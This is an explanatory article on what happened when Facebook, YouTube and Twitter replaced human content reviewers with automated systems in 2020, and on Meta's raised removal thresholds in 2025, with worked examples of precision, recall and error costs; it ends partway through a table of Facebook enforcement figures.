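# What Happened When Platforms Replaced Human Moderators with Automated Systems

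## How platforms enforced their rules before March 2020, and what changed

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and videos may stay on an online platform. By early 2020 the largest platforms used both software and people to do this. Software searched for likely violations and handled the simpler ones on its own. Tens of thousands of reviewers, most employed by outside contractors, decided much of the rest. In mid-March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent most of these reviewers home and let software make many of the decisions that people had been making.

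March 2020 was one of the few times large platforms suddenly had to run without most of their reviewers, though nobody planned it as a test of automation. The question of what software can decide alone came up again in 2026, when Meta (formerly Facebook) moved to replace reviewers with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Understanding what happened in 2020 requires knowing what the reviewers did, which was much more than delete posts.

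### The path of one post

Suppose that in February 2020 somebody posts a photograph to Facebook with a caption that may or may not insult a religious group.

The first check is matching, in which software compares the photograph with material that people have already judged and looks for copies and near-copies. This lets one human decision apply to many posts. In a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament, Facebook (2020) reported that in April 2020 it had put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of content based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, an average of more than 6,000 labels per article. Those labels marked false claims, which Facebook mostly labelled rather than removed, but copies of a banned image pose the same kind of problem.

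If the photograph matches nothing, it goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a particular rule. The platform sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Platforms use more than one classifier. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters on a press call on 18 March 2020 that the company tracked about 20 categories of harmful content and that each needed somewhat different systems (transcript in Facebook, 2020).

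What the software did with a post depended on the category. In a November 2018 call, Zuckerberg explained that it could remove spam or nudity by itself but generally flagged hate speech or bullying for a person to review (Facebook, 2018). YouTube likewise said that it normally used machine learning to detect potentially harmful videos and send them to human reviewers. The photograph with the doubtful caption therefore joins a review queue, which it can also reach if a user reports it. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a study from New York University's Stern School of Business, reports that Facebook's systems and users together flagged more than three million items a day (Barrett, 2020).

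A reviewer then reads the caption, looks at the picture and decides whether the post breaks Facebook's published rules, the Community Standards. If it does, Facebook removes it and may also penalize the account. Facebook can disable an account, Twitter can suspend one permanently, and YouTube issues "strikes", which are formal marks against a channel. The last stage is the appeal. Facebook normally let users ask for a second review of their removed posts, and Barrett's chart of the process also shows a possible appeal after a decision to leave a post up.

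Barrett counted about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products combined, and about 1,500 for Twitter. Facebook often gave a much larger number for its "safety" staff, which Facebook (2018) put at around 30,000, but only half of them reviewed content. The company declined to tell Barrett what share of its reviewers worked for contractors.

Reviewers' decisions also trained the classifiers, which needed new labelled examples as rules, slang and evasions changed. Zuckerberg acknowledged on the March call that over the long term, with fewer people involved, the training of the AI "degrades". Reviewers also heard appeals and checked the software's output, which is how a platform finds out how often its software is wrong. A platform that sends its reviewers home therefore loses new training examples and much of its ability to notice errors,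 as well as the reviewers' decisions.

The reviewers still made mistakes. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that they made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. Barrett used that rate to estimate 300,000 mistakes a day, which assumes that a person looked at all three million items flagged each day.

### How to count the mistakes

An enforcement system can make two kinds of error. It can remove a post that breaks no rule (a false positive) or leave up a post that breaks one (a false negative). A platform with many false positives over-enforces its rules, one with many false negatives under-enforces them, and a platform can easily do both at once.

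The invented counts below cover 10,000 posts, 500 of which break a rule. One classifier scores each post from 0 to 1, and the platform tries two thresholds on the same scores.

| | Remove above 0.9 | Remove above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 320 | 430 |
| Permitted posts removed (false positives) | 80 | 270 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up (false negatives) | 180 | 70 |
| Permitted posts left up | 9,420 | 9,230 |
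| Precision | 80% | 61% |
| Recall | 64% | 86% |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, which is 320 out of 400 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system removed, which is 320 out of 500 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold removes 110 more posts that break the rules and 190 more that don't. The classifier is equally good in both columns, and only the platform's preference between the two kinds of error has changed.

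Company reports also regularly use two other measures, prevalence and the reversal rate. Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that fall on rule-breaking content. If the 10,000 posts collect a million views, and 2,000 of those views are of posts that break a rule, prevalence is 0.2%. Platforms estimate it by having people review the content shown in a sample of views. Because prevalence counts views, one rule-breaking post that a million people see raises it far more than a thousand that nobody sees. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns. If 50 of the 400 people who lost a post at the higher threshold appeal, and 20 win, the reversal rate is 40%, although only 20% of the removals were wrong. The two rates differ because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those who lost a post.

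In practice, no platform has the complete table. A platform can estimate precision by rechecking some of its removals, but to estimate recall it must also search the posts still up for violations it missed. Companies most readily publish the number of removals (Meta's broader count, "content actioned", includes items that it covered with a warning), but readers cannot work out precision or recall from a count of 400 or 700 removals. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company set up a group of outside experts in statistics, criminology and other fields to assess whether its published metrics were meaningful.

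### The week of 16 March 2020

YouTube announced the change on 16 March 2020, and Twitter and Facebook followed the same day. YouTube (2020) expected "some accidental removal" of content that didn't break its rules.

Facebook gave the fullest account of why its reviewers could not work from home. Zuckerberg's main reason was that people who spend their shifts reviewing suicide or self-injury content need psychological support. The company provided this in its contractors' offices, through resilience training and compulsory breaks, and saw no good way to enforce it in the homes of people it did not employ. Privacy was another concern, since reviewers sometimes see personal data; NZ Herald reported that the work could involve people's private Facebook accounts. Facebook also had to negotiate new arrangements with each contracting firm, which took time. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, in Lawfare's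 *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, also cited a lack of equipment and the risk that children at home would see the material. Much less is public about the other two companies. A YouTube spokeswoman would not say whether reviewers could screen videos remotely, according to BloombergQuint's *YouTube Increases Automated Moderation to Keep Humans Home*.

The companies' warnings differed more than the coverage at the time suggested. YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review, and that creators should expect more removals, including wrongful ones. YouTube deliberately chose to over-enforce, but to soften the effect it would issue strikes only when it was highly confident that a video broke the rules. Creators could still appeal, though appeals would be slower. In a companion statement, *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our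 offices*, YouTube's owner Google admitted that automated systems "are not always as accurate or granular" as human reviewers.

Twitter (2020) warned that its automated systems could lack the context its teams brought, and promised not to permanently suspend any account based on software alone. Both companies let software take down content but withheld the heaviest penalty where they trusted the software least.

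Facebook's position shifted within the week. In its first statement, on Monday evening, it conceded that there might be longer response times and more mistakes, but did not expect people to notice much. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2020) criticised that statement as less forthcoming than those of Facebook's rivals. On Thursday 19 March, Facebook (2020) wrote more bluntly in its running log of pandemic measures that it expected more mistakes, would not get to some user reports at all, and would probably not review posts again when people disputed their removal. Advertisers had learned a day earlier that more of their ads would be wrongly rejected.

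Facebook kept human reviewers on its most sensitive queues, moving child exploitation, terrorism, and suicide and self-injury from contractors to its own full-time employees. Harmful claims about COVID-19 also had priority. Zuckerberg wanted more people than before working on suicide and self-injury because he feared isolation would harm people's mental health. He acknowledged that categories with less immediate physical danger would get less attention. When reporters asked how much the company would rely on AI, he pointed them to its published figures on how much of each type of content its systems found before any user reported it. That share was 98 or 99 percent for terrorism, so he expected Facebook to miss little more terrorist content than before in the short run.

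That inference is weaker than it seems because the percentage covers only content that Facebook took down. It leaves out content that neither software nor users found, so it does not measure recall. It also does not measure precision, since software can find nearly all the removed posts before users report them even if many of those posts were removed wrongly.

### The fault in the anti-spam software

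On Tuesday 17 March, one day after the announcements, Facebook began removing ordinary news links as spam. The Associated Press reported in *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020) that users complained they could not post stories about school closures and other effects of the outbreak. WITNESS collected examples in half an hour, including an Atlantic article urging people to cancel gatherings, a Vice article on domestic abuse during lockdown, and fundraisers for bar workers who had lost their income.

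The obvious explanation for Facebook's blocking of genuine COVID-19 news was that its automated systems were making mistakes without human reviewers. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, was more cautious, saying that this "might" be the start of machine learning going wrong with less human oversight, as quoted in Sophos' *Facebook accidentally blocks genuine COVID-19 news* (2020). Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied any connection. In posts reproduced in Scroll.in's *Facebook mistakenly deletes many news articles, claiming they violate community standards* (2020), he blamed a bug in a system that removes links to abusive websites. He added that the bug had affected posts on all topics and that Facebook had restored them.

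Rosen had an interest in giving that answer and offered no technical detail, but it fits the other facts better. Software already acted alone on spam, so a fault there could do damage even with reviewers at work. The timing also counts against the rival theory, because Facebook had said only the evening before that it would send contractors home over the course of that week. A fuller staff might have caught the fault sooner, but no public evidence settles that. Accounts that treat the episode as the first result of the switch go beyond the evidence. *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (Gerrard, 2020), for instance, presents it as a near-instant problem with relying on AI. The episode is better evidence that one faulty rule in an automated system can remove a great many legitimate posts before anyone steps in.

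### Why the comparison is rough

Researchers saw early on that they might learn from the switch. Douek called it a "natural experiment", meaning an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing and lets them observe the effect, and she urged the platforms to preserve their data and open it to academics. Marc Faddoul of the University of California, Berkeley, called it a "forced experiment" in Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*. But much else changed in March 2020 besides the number of reviewers, which makes the effect of the switch harder to isolate.

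In March 2020 Facebook banned the sale of masks, then of hand sanitiser, disinfecting wipes and test kits, and between 1 March and mid-May it removed more than 2.5 million posts under these bans. Because the bans were new, these removals can't properly be compared with January's. By 1 April Twitter had widened its definition of harm to cover content that went against the guidance of public health authorities. Barrett mentions volunteers sewing masks for doctors and nurses, whose posts Facebook's software mistook for profiteering, and he takes this as confirmation that automation would make more mistakes. It may be, but the ban was only weeks old, and inexperienced human reviewers might have made the same mistakes. Facebook allowed sales of non-medical masks again in June and of sanitiser in August, so rule changes also distort comparisons with the later months of 2020.

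Users, who were at home, frightened and online, also changed their behaviour. Zuckerberg said that calls on WhatsApp and Messenger had more than doubled. Nobody moderates private calls, but posts were multiplying too, and a report of 31 March on the public radio station WYSU (2020) described the volume that platforms had to review as "skyrocketing". The mix of content also changed. Gerrard suspected that the coded language people use to discuss self-harm had shifted along with their experiences, which would leave moderators and software looking for the wrong words. Faddoul reported that state propagandists and the Islamic State group were trying to take advantage of the overloaded review systems. If that is right, the absence of reviewers also altered what people posted.

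In the same weeks that its reviewers left, Facebook was extending automated enforcement to the newly banned goods, and it promised to keep adjusting its systems as it monitored their performance. A higher removal total in April than in February would therefore not show whether Facebook had only replaced reviewers with software or had also expanded what the software enforced.

Someone who sees only the number of removals can't tell whether a platform lowered its threshold or people posted more. In the invented table, removals rise from 400 to 700 when the platform lowers its threshold from 0.9, and precision falls from 80% to 61%. If the threshold stays at 0.9 and people post 75% more of the same material, removals also rise from 400 to 700, but precision stays at 80%.

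The loss of reviewers was never total, and it eased gradually. By 12 May, a majority of the contract reviewers could work from home and a small number of volunteers had begun returning to offices, according to Facebook's (2020) transcript of remarks by Zuckerberg. Because Facebook reports its enforcement figures by quarter, those for the first quarter of 2020 include about two weeks of the new arrangements, and those for the second combine the worst of the shortage with much of the recovery.

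These problems affect some comparisons less than others. Facebook kept human reviewers on suicide and child exploitation content and reduced their numbers elsewhere, so comparing categories within the same quarter is more informative than comparing worldwide totals, although Facebook chose those categories for their severity and not at random. Decisions that a platform later rechecked are more useful still, because they distinguish wrongful removals from correct ones. When a company announced in advance whether it would err toward removing too much or too little, as YouTube did, researchers can at least check whether its errors went that way.

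## Moving the removal threshold: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025

A platform that loses most of its reviewers can leave up the posts they would have judged unless its software is nearly certain that they break its rules, or it can remove posts on weaker evidence. YouTube chose to remove more, and in August 2020 it published results for its first full quarter under that policy. In January 2025 Meta, which faced no comparable emergency, set its software to remove less.

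### How costs set the threshold

Where a threshold should lie depends on how bad the platform thinks each kind of error is. Suppose that a classifier's score is a calibrated probability, so that of every 100 videos with a score of 0.8, about 80 really do break the rule. Write p for that probability, C_FP for the cost of removing an innocent video and C_FN for the cost of leaving up one that breaks a rule. Removal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the video up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when the second cost exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

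p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A platform that considers a wrongful removal and a miss equally bad should remove every video that scores above 0.5. If it thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, its threshold should be 0.9. If it thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold drops to 0.2, and four out of five videos with that score are harmless. Anyone who would give up four harmless videos to get rid of one that endangers a child therefore accepts removing videos that are probably harmless.

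The formula does not include the classifier's accuracy, so a better classifier does not change the threshold. It does give fewer videos a middling score, so fewer decisions depend on where the threshold is.

In a hypothetical example of this tradeoff, software has flagged 10,000 videos, 5,200 of which break a rule, and the platform compares a strict threshold with a loose one.

| | Strict | Loose | Difference |
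|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 3,000 | 6,000 | +3,000 |
| Removed correctly | 2,850 | 4,800 | +1,950 |
| Removed wrongly | 150 | 1,200 | +1,050 |
| Rule-breaking videos left up | 2,350 | 400 | −1,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 80% | |
| Recall | 55% | 92% | |

Loosening the threshold doubles removals but increases wrongful removals eightfold. Of the 3,000 videos removed only under the loose threshold, 65% break a rule, compared with 95% of those removed under both thresholds. The overall precision of 80% averages the two groups, so it overstates the precision of the additional removals.

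If both errors count the same, the strict threshold produces 2,500 errors (150 wrongful removals plus 2,350 misses) and the loose one produces 1,600, so the platform should prefer the loose one. If a wrongful removal counts three times as much as a miss, the weighted totals are 2,800 for the strict threshold and 4,000 for the loose one, so the platform should prefer the strict one. The totals are equal when a wrongful removal counts about 1.9 times as much as a miss.

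No platform can apply the rule this neatly, because there is no agreed way to weigh the harm of wrongly removing a video against that of leaving extremist propaganda up for an hour. The scores may also be badly calibrated. A classifier trained on videos from 2019 could easily have misjudged those from April 2020, and the reviewers whose decisions would have exposed the problem were at home. The rule still helps in interpreting what the companies did, because it separates the weight a platform gives each kind of error from its software's ability to distinguish violating content from acceptable content.

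### YouTube removes more

Before the pandemic, YouTube's reviewers found every quarter that millions of the videos flagged by its software broke no rule, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). If "millions" means at least two million, and YouTube was removing about six million videos a quarter, then roughly a quarter or more of the flagged videos broke no rule. These false alarms did little harm while a person checked flagged videos before removal, since each took only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Without that check, a false alarm could lead to the removal of a video that broke no rule.

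YouTube described two ways to cope with having fewer reviewers. It could limit enforcement to what they could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more rule-breaking videos up, or it could let its software "cast a wider net" and accept more wrongful removals. YouTube chose the wider net "because responsibility is our top priority". That choice treats removing too much as more responsible than removing too little, which is a judgment about relative harm that a classifier cannot supply.

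YouTube's removals rose to 11.4 million in the second quarter of 2020, its highest quarterly total to that point. For the previous quarter, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) gives 6.1 million. YouTube said removals more than doubled, which fits only the lower figure. Google's log of revisions to this data, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, contains no correction to the 2020 removal totals that would explain the gap. The increase was therefore between 87% and 104%.

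The 2020 record is a little less striking beside older figures. YouTube first reported 9.8 million removals for the first quarter of 2018, when its reviewers were at work, but later corrected the figure because it included some copyright removals. Quarterly totals evidently varied a good deal even without a pandemic. But YouTube itself attributed the 2020 jump to its own choice, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of a policy that removed creators' videos.

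YouTube lowered its removal threshold more for some types of content than others. It accepted lower accuracy in what it called sensitive areas, naming violent extremism and child safety, and acknowledged that it removed more innocent content there as a result. Removals of content that its systems flagged as possibly belonging to those two areas more than tripled. Besides abuse, the child-safety rules covered what YouTube described as dares, challenges and other "innocently posted content" that might put minors at risk. A classifier can only estimate whether such videos are dangerous, so it could easily catch many harmless ones.

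Child safety became the largest category of removals, at 3.8 million videos, followed by spam at 3.2 million and nudity at 1.7 million, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. TheWrap reported that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. If the threefold rise applies to child safety and extremism together, they accounted for more than half of the additional removals. TheWrap reported that child safety removals only doubled, in which case the share would be just under half. Either way, YouTube relaxed its standard of evidence most where it thought missing a violation would do the most harm, as the cost rule recommends.

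The share of removals that came before anyone had watched the video fell from 64.7% in the last quarter of 2019, according to Google's log, to 42% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios. (Axios's three view categories add up to only 90%, so one of them must be a misprint, but even 52% would be a clear drop.) The drop is surprising because software acting alone might be expected to be faster. Perhaps much of the increase in removals came from videos that had been up for some time and that a stricter threshold would have left alone, but YouTube offered no explanation.

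YouTube also reduced the harm from each wrongful removal by withholding strikes, as it had promised in March, unless a person had reviewed the video or the company was very confident that it broke a rule. In effect, it ran two thresholds, a low one for removing the video and a high one for punishing the creator. Under the cost rule, a strike adds to C_FP, so withholding it lowers the score at which removal is worthwhile. YouTube also put more staff on appeals to limit the harm from mistakes, and it reversed half of the removals that creators appealed, up from a quarter.

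None of this shows how many of the additional five to six million removals were wrong. YouTube did not publish a recheck of a random sample or an estimate of how much harmful material the additional removals kept from viewers. Its figures show that it removed far more material and knowingly accepted more mistakes, but not that viewers were much safer as a result.

YouTube later modified the policy. In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. According to Tubefilter's account of the interview, he conceded that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that erring on the side of protection might have led to a "slightly higher" number of video removals. The total had in fact roughly doubled. Mohan wanted people to make the more nuanced decisions, especially on hate speech, medical misinformation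 and harassment. YouTube had already announced in August that it would send returning reviewers wherever they would have the highest impact. Tubefilter asked how many had come back but had no number to report.

### Meta removes less

Mark Zuckerberg announced the opposite policy in a video on 7 January 2025. He said Meta's filters had been scanning for every kind of violation. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) promised to limit them to illegal content and severe violations, and to act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing content. He acknowledged that this "means we're going to catch less bad stuff", but said fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts. He argued that wrongly removing even 1% of posts would affect millions of people.

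These two changes work differently, though coverage often conflated them. A higher threshold leaves up only the lowest-scoring of the posts that would previously have been removed. Waiting for a report leaves up posts regardless of their score, so a bullying comment with a score of 0.99 stays up until somebody complains. The cost rule can easily justify a higher threshold, since the platform only has to consider wrongful removals worse than it did before. Ignoring a score of 0.99 is much harder to justify, unless the scores are unreliable or unreported violations do almost no harm. A crude joke among friends may do almost no harm, but that looks doubtful for abuse in a group whose members all enjoy it and have no reason to report it.

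At the same time, Meta dropped some of its rules on immigration and gender, ended fact-checking in the United States and began recommending political posts again. Many observers saw these changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to an AFP report, The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Whatever the motive, the threshold may still have been too low. EFF (2025), an American digital rights organisation, supported moves toward freer expression regardless of their political motivation, and was encouraged that Meta recognised how many mistakes automated flagging had caused. It noted that some of those mistakes had suppressed LGBTQ+ content.

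In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the changes the company made in response. It audited its automated systems, and if one made too many mistakes, Meta switched it off while working on it. The company also gave other classifiers additional signals to improve their accuracy, raised thresholds, and in some cases required more than one layer of review before a removal.

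Meta reported that these steps had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a figure of more than 90%, but this was Facebook's worldwide precision, not a further reduction in mistakes.

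Removals also fell steeply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Facebook acted on 3.4 million items under its rules on hateful conduct, the lowest number since 2018. Some of the decline was unrelated to policy; a bug, for instance, reduced the count for organised hate. But Meta said that it was acting on less content, and detecting a smaller share of it itself rather than through users' reports, partly because it was trying to make fewer mistakes.

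Social Media Today, a trade publication, objected that a company removing far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. If a platform halves its removals and its precision stays the same, wrongful removals also halve, even though each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), which explains how the company counts wrongful removals, likewise says that more enforcement at a stable precision produces more mistakes.

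Meta's figures suggest that a large part of its reduction in mistakes, perhaps most of it, came from removing less content. In December 2024, before the change, Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals were wrong. By the third quarter of 2025, the worldwide share was about 10% on Facebook and no more than 13% on Instagram. A removal on Facebook was therefore at best half as likely to be wrong as before, and possibly no less likely. Even in the best case, cutting mistakes by 75% would require halving the number of removals. The comparison is rough because the reported cuts in mistakes apply to the United States while the error rates are worldwide, and the December 2024 estimate leaves out some spam. Engadget also noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first 50% reduction.

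That is still an improvement for users whose harmless posts stay up, whether or not precision rose. But many mistakes remained. Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial. Meta had not published such counts before, so they don't show how much the worldwide total fell. A stricter threshold also doesn't prevent mistakes caused by software faults. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In autumn 2026, Meta blamed system errors for restrictions on a Brazilian presidential campaign and an American protest coalition, among others, as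 Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

### What happened to the content that stayed up

Meta reported that prevalence hardly changed in most categories, although it should have risen if Meta was now leaving up more posts that broke its rules. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
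|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but not all of the increase can be attributed to the policy. Because of the change in labelling, figures from before and after the summer of 2025 are not quite comparable, and wars and attacks put more violent footage in circulation whatever the threshold. But for the second quarter of 2025, Meta gave its own mistake-reduction work as the cause and then took additional measures to limit the damage. At the end of the year it adjusted its detection software and prevalence fell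 by about a fifth, as one would expect if software had been holding the number down. The latest rise, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to events, took the figure above its previous peak.

Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose more modestly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta reported another increase in the third quarter and attributed it largely to the same change in labelling. Software was also finding a smaller share of such content, and Social Media Today calculated that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%. The figures for nudity are harder to interpret because Meta attributed most of the increases during 2025 to changes in measurement.

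Even the largest of these numbers is small. An increase from 0.06% to 0.09% means three more views in every 10,000. Defenders of the policy can reasonably say that Meta spared many innocent posts with little effect on the average user. Critics have two good reasons to doubt that prevalence can support that conclusion.

Meta changed the rules by which it measures violations. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argued that the January changes affected how Meta assesses and reports hate speech, so its report probably didn't reflect what was happening on its platforms. A post about immigrants that counted as a violation in December 2024 might have been allowed by March. It would then drop out of the prevalence figure even if just as many people saw it. Stricter rules can also raise the measured rate of violations. According to Google, YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly when it tightened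 its rules on online gambling in early 2025.

The pattern across categories fits this objection rather well. Zuckerberg had said Meta would relax its rules on immigration and gender, which fall mainly under hateful conduct. Meta maintains that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. The prevalence of violent content and bullying, which Zuckerberg had not singled out for looser rules, did increase. This does not prove that hateful posts became more common, but because Meta had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, the lack of a reported increase is weak evidence that they did not.

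Another problem with prevalence is that it averages over everyone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta's enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. In June 2026 it published a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before the policy change and the six months after. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900.

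Meta replied that it could not address a report it had not seen before publication, and cited its figures on hateful conduct. Both sides' figures may be correct. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, so a few thousand additional threats against politicians would not noticeably change a platform-wide average, even though they would matter very much to the politicians.

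The study is less conclusive about the cause. A new president took office in the same month, and Meta had begun to recommend more political content, so members of Congress probably attracted more comments of every kind. But that alone would not explain the whole pattern, because each type of abuse should then have grown by about the same factor. Threats and hate more than quadrupled, while bullying grew two and a half times. Either people became more extreme, Meta removed less of the worst material, or both happened, but a count of comments can't show which. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta Platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* (2025) describes a survey of about 7,000 active users that also found a surge in harmful content, but users' recollections are weaker evidence than a count.

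Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, urged the company to assess the "potential adverse effects" of the January changes, according to GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking*. Meta could assess the effect of the threshold alone by taking a random sample of the posts that its software would have removed under the old settings, having people judge them, and publishing how many broke a rule and how many views they received. The quarterly prevalence figures are a poor substitute because they also reflect changes in rules, labelling and world events.

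### The cases between the two thresholds

YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025 treated the clearest and most dangerous material similarly. YouTube was quickest to remove suspected extremism and content that endangered children, and Meta kept using software to search for terrorism, child exploitation and drugs. They differed on material in the middle of the range. A harassing comment with a middling score would probably have been removed under YouTube's policy but left up under Meta's, because YouTube was more willing than Meta to remove acceptable posts by mistake in order to catch violations.

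That middle range of doubtful cases was large, at least on YouTube in 2020. YouTube's removals roughly doubled, so if most of the increase came from the lower threshold, nearly as many videos lay between the old and new thresholds as above the old one.

Meta's experience can be read as more encouraging. If it eliminated most of its mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed flat in most categories, the mistakes may have been concentrated in certain systems and at certain scores, where an audit could find them. Meta did find some badly performing classifiers and switch them off. But flat prevalence doesn't establish that Meta missed few violations, because prevalence counts views. About two thirds of the videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 had ten views or fewer, according to Axios. If doubtful posts on Facebook have similarly small audiences, Meta could leave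 up many violations without visibly changing prevalence.

The new threshold did not help either company distinguish a harmful post from a harmless one with the same score. In the invented example, the 1,950 rule-breaking videos and 1,050 innocent ones between the two thresholds are either all removed or all left up. Separating them takes more information about each video. YouTube's reviewers had provided that information when they cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter, and Meta regained some of it in 2025 through additional signals and second reviews.

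Moving the removal threshold reduces either wrongful removals or missed violations by increasing the other, so a system that reduces both must be better at telling violations from permitted posts. Meta claimed such an improvement in November 2026, when it said that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

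## Where removals fell: Facebook, Instagram and Twitter without reviewers

After most of its reviewers went home, YouTube roughly doubled its removals by letting software act on weaker evidence. Facebook's removals of hate speech also more than doubled. But its removals of suicide and self-injury content fell by nearly half, and by almost four fifths on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Much of the difference came from how much each category depended on people to make the final decision.

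### Finding a post and deciding on it

On Facebook's press call of 12 May 2020, Guy Rosen said the company could let software remove a post without human review when it was "very confident" that the post broke a rule. When too few reviewers are working, software still removes those posts, but doubtful ones stay up until someone reviews them.

The number of removals in a category is therefore roughly:

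R = A + c × min(Q, K)

Here A is the number of posts that software removes on its own, Q is the number waiting for a reviewer, K is the number that reviewers have time to judge, and c is the share of judged posts that they find break a rule. Sending reviewers home lowers K, and how much that matters depends on A.

Suppose that software flags 100,000 posts in each of two categories, such as spam and self-injury, and that reviewers remove 60% of the posts they check. For spam, software removes 90,000 posts alone and sends 10,000 to reviewers, for a total of 96,000 removals. For self-injury, it removes 10,000 alone and sends 90,000 to reviewers, for a total of 64,000. If reviewers can check only a third of the posts sent to them, spam removals fall by 4%, to 92,000, while self-injury removals fall by 56%, to 28,000. A platform can make up the difference by having software remove more posts alone,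 either by lowering the threshold for automatic removal, as YouTube did, or by extending automatic removal to new kinds of content.

Losing reviewers reduces removals further when a platform uses matching, because each image a reviewer confirms also leads to the removal of its copies. If each confirmed image leads to 20 further removals, confirming 100 fewer images means 2,100 fewer removals, nearly all of which would have appeared as automatic in the platform's statistics.

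The share of removed posts that software finds before users report them is thus a poor guide to how well a platform will moderate content without human reviewers. On the May call, Zuckerberg put that share at about 90% for suicide and self-harm content on Instagram, up from 78% a year earlier. That same quarter, removals of such content collapsed. Software could find most of these posts, but Facebook still needed people to judge many of them.

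### The second quarter of 2020

The table compares the first and second quarters of 2020. The first quarter includes only about two weeks without most reviewers. The counts of content actioned come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Category | Platform | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
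| Suicide and self-injury | Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 2.8 million | 3.1 million | +11% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
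| Drug sales | Facebook | 7.9 million | 5.8 million | −27% |
| Bullying and harassment | Facebook | 2.3 million | 2.4 million | +4% |
| Terrorism | Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Hate speech | Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |
| Hate speech | Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

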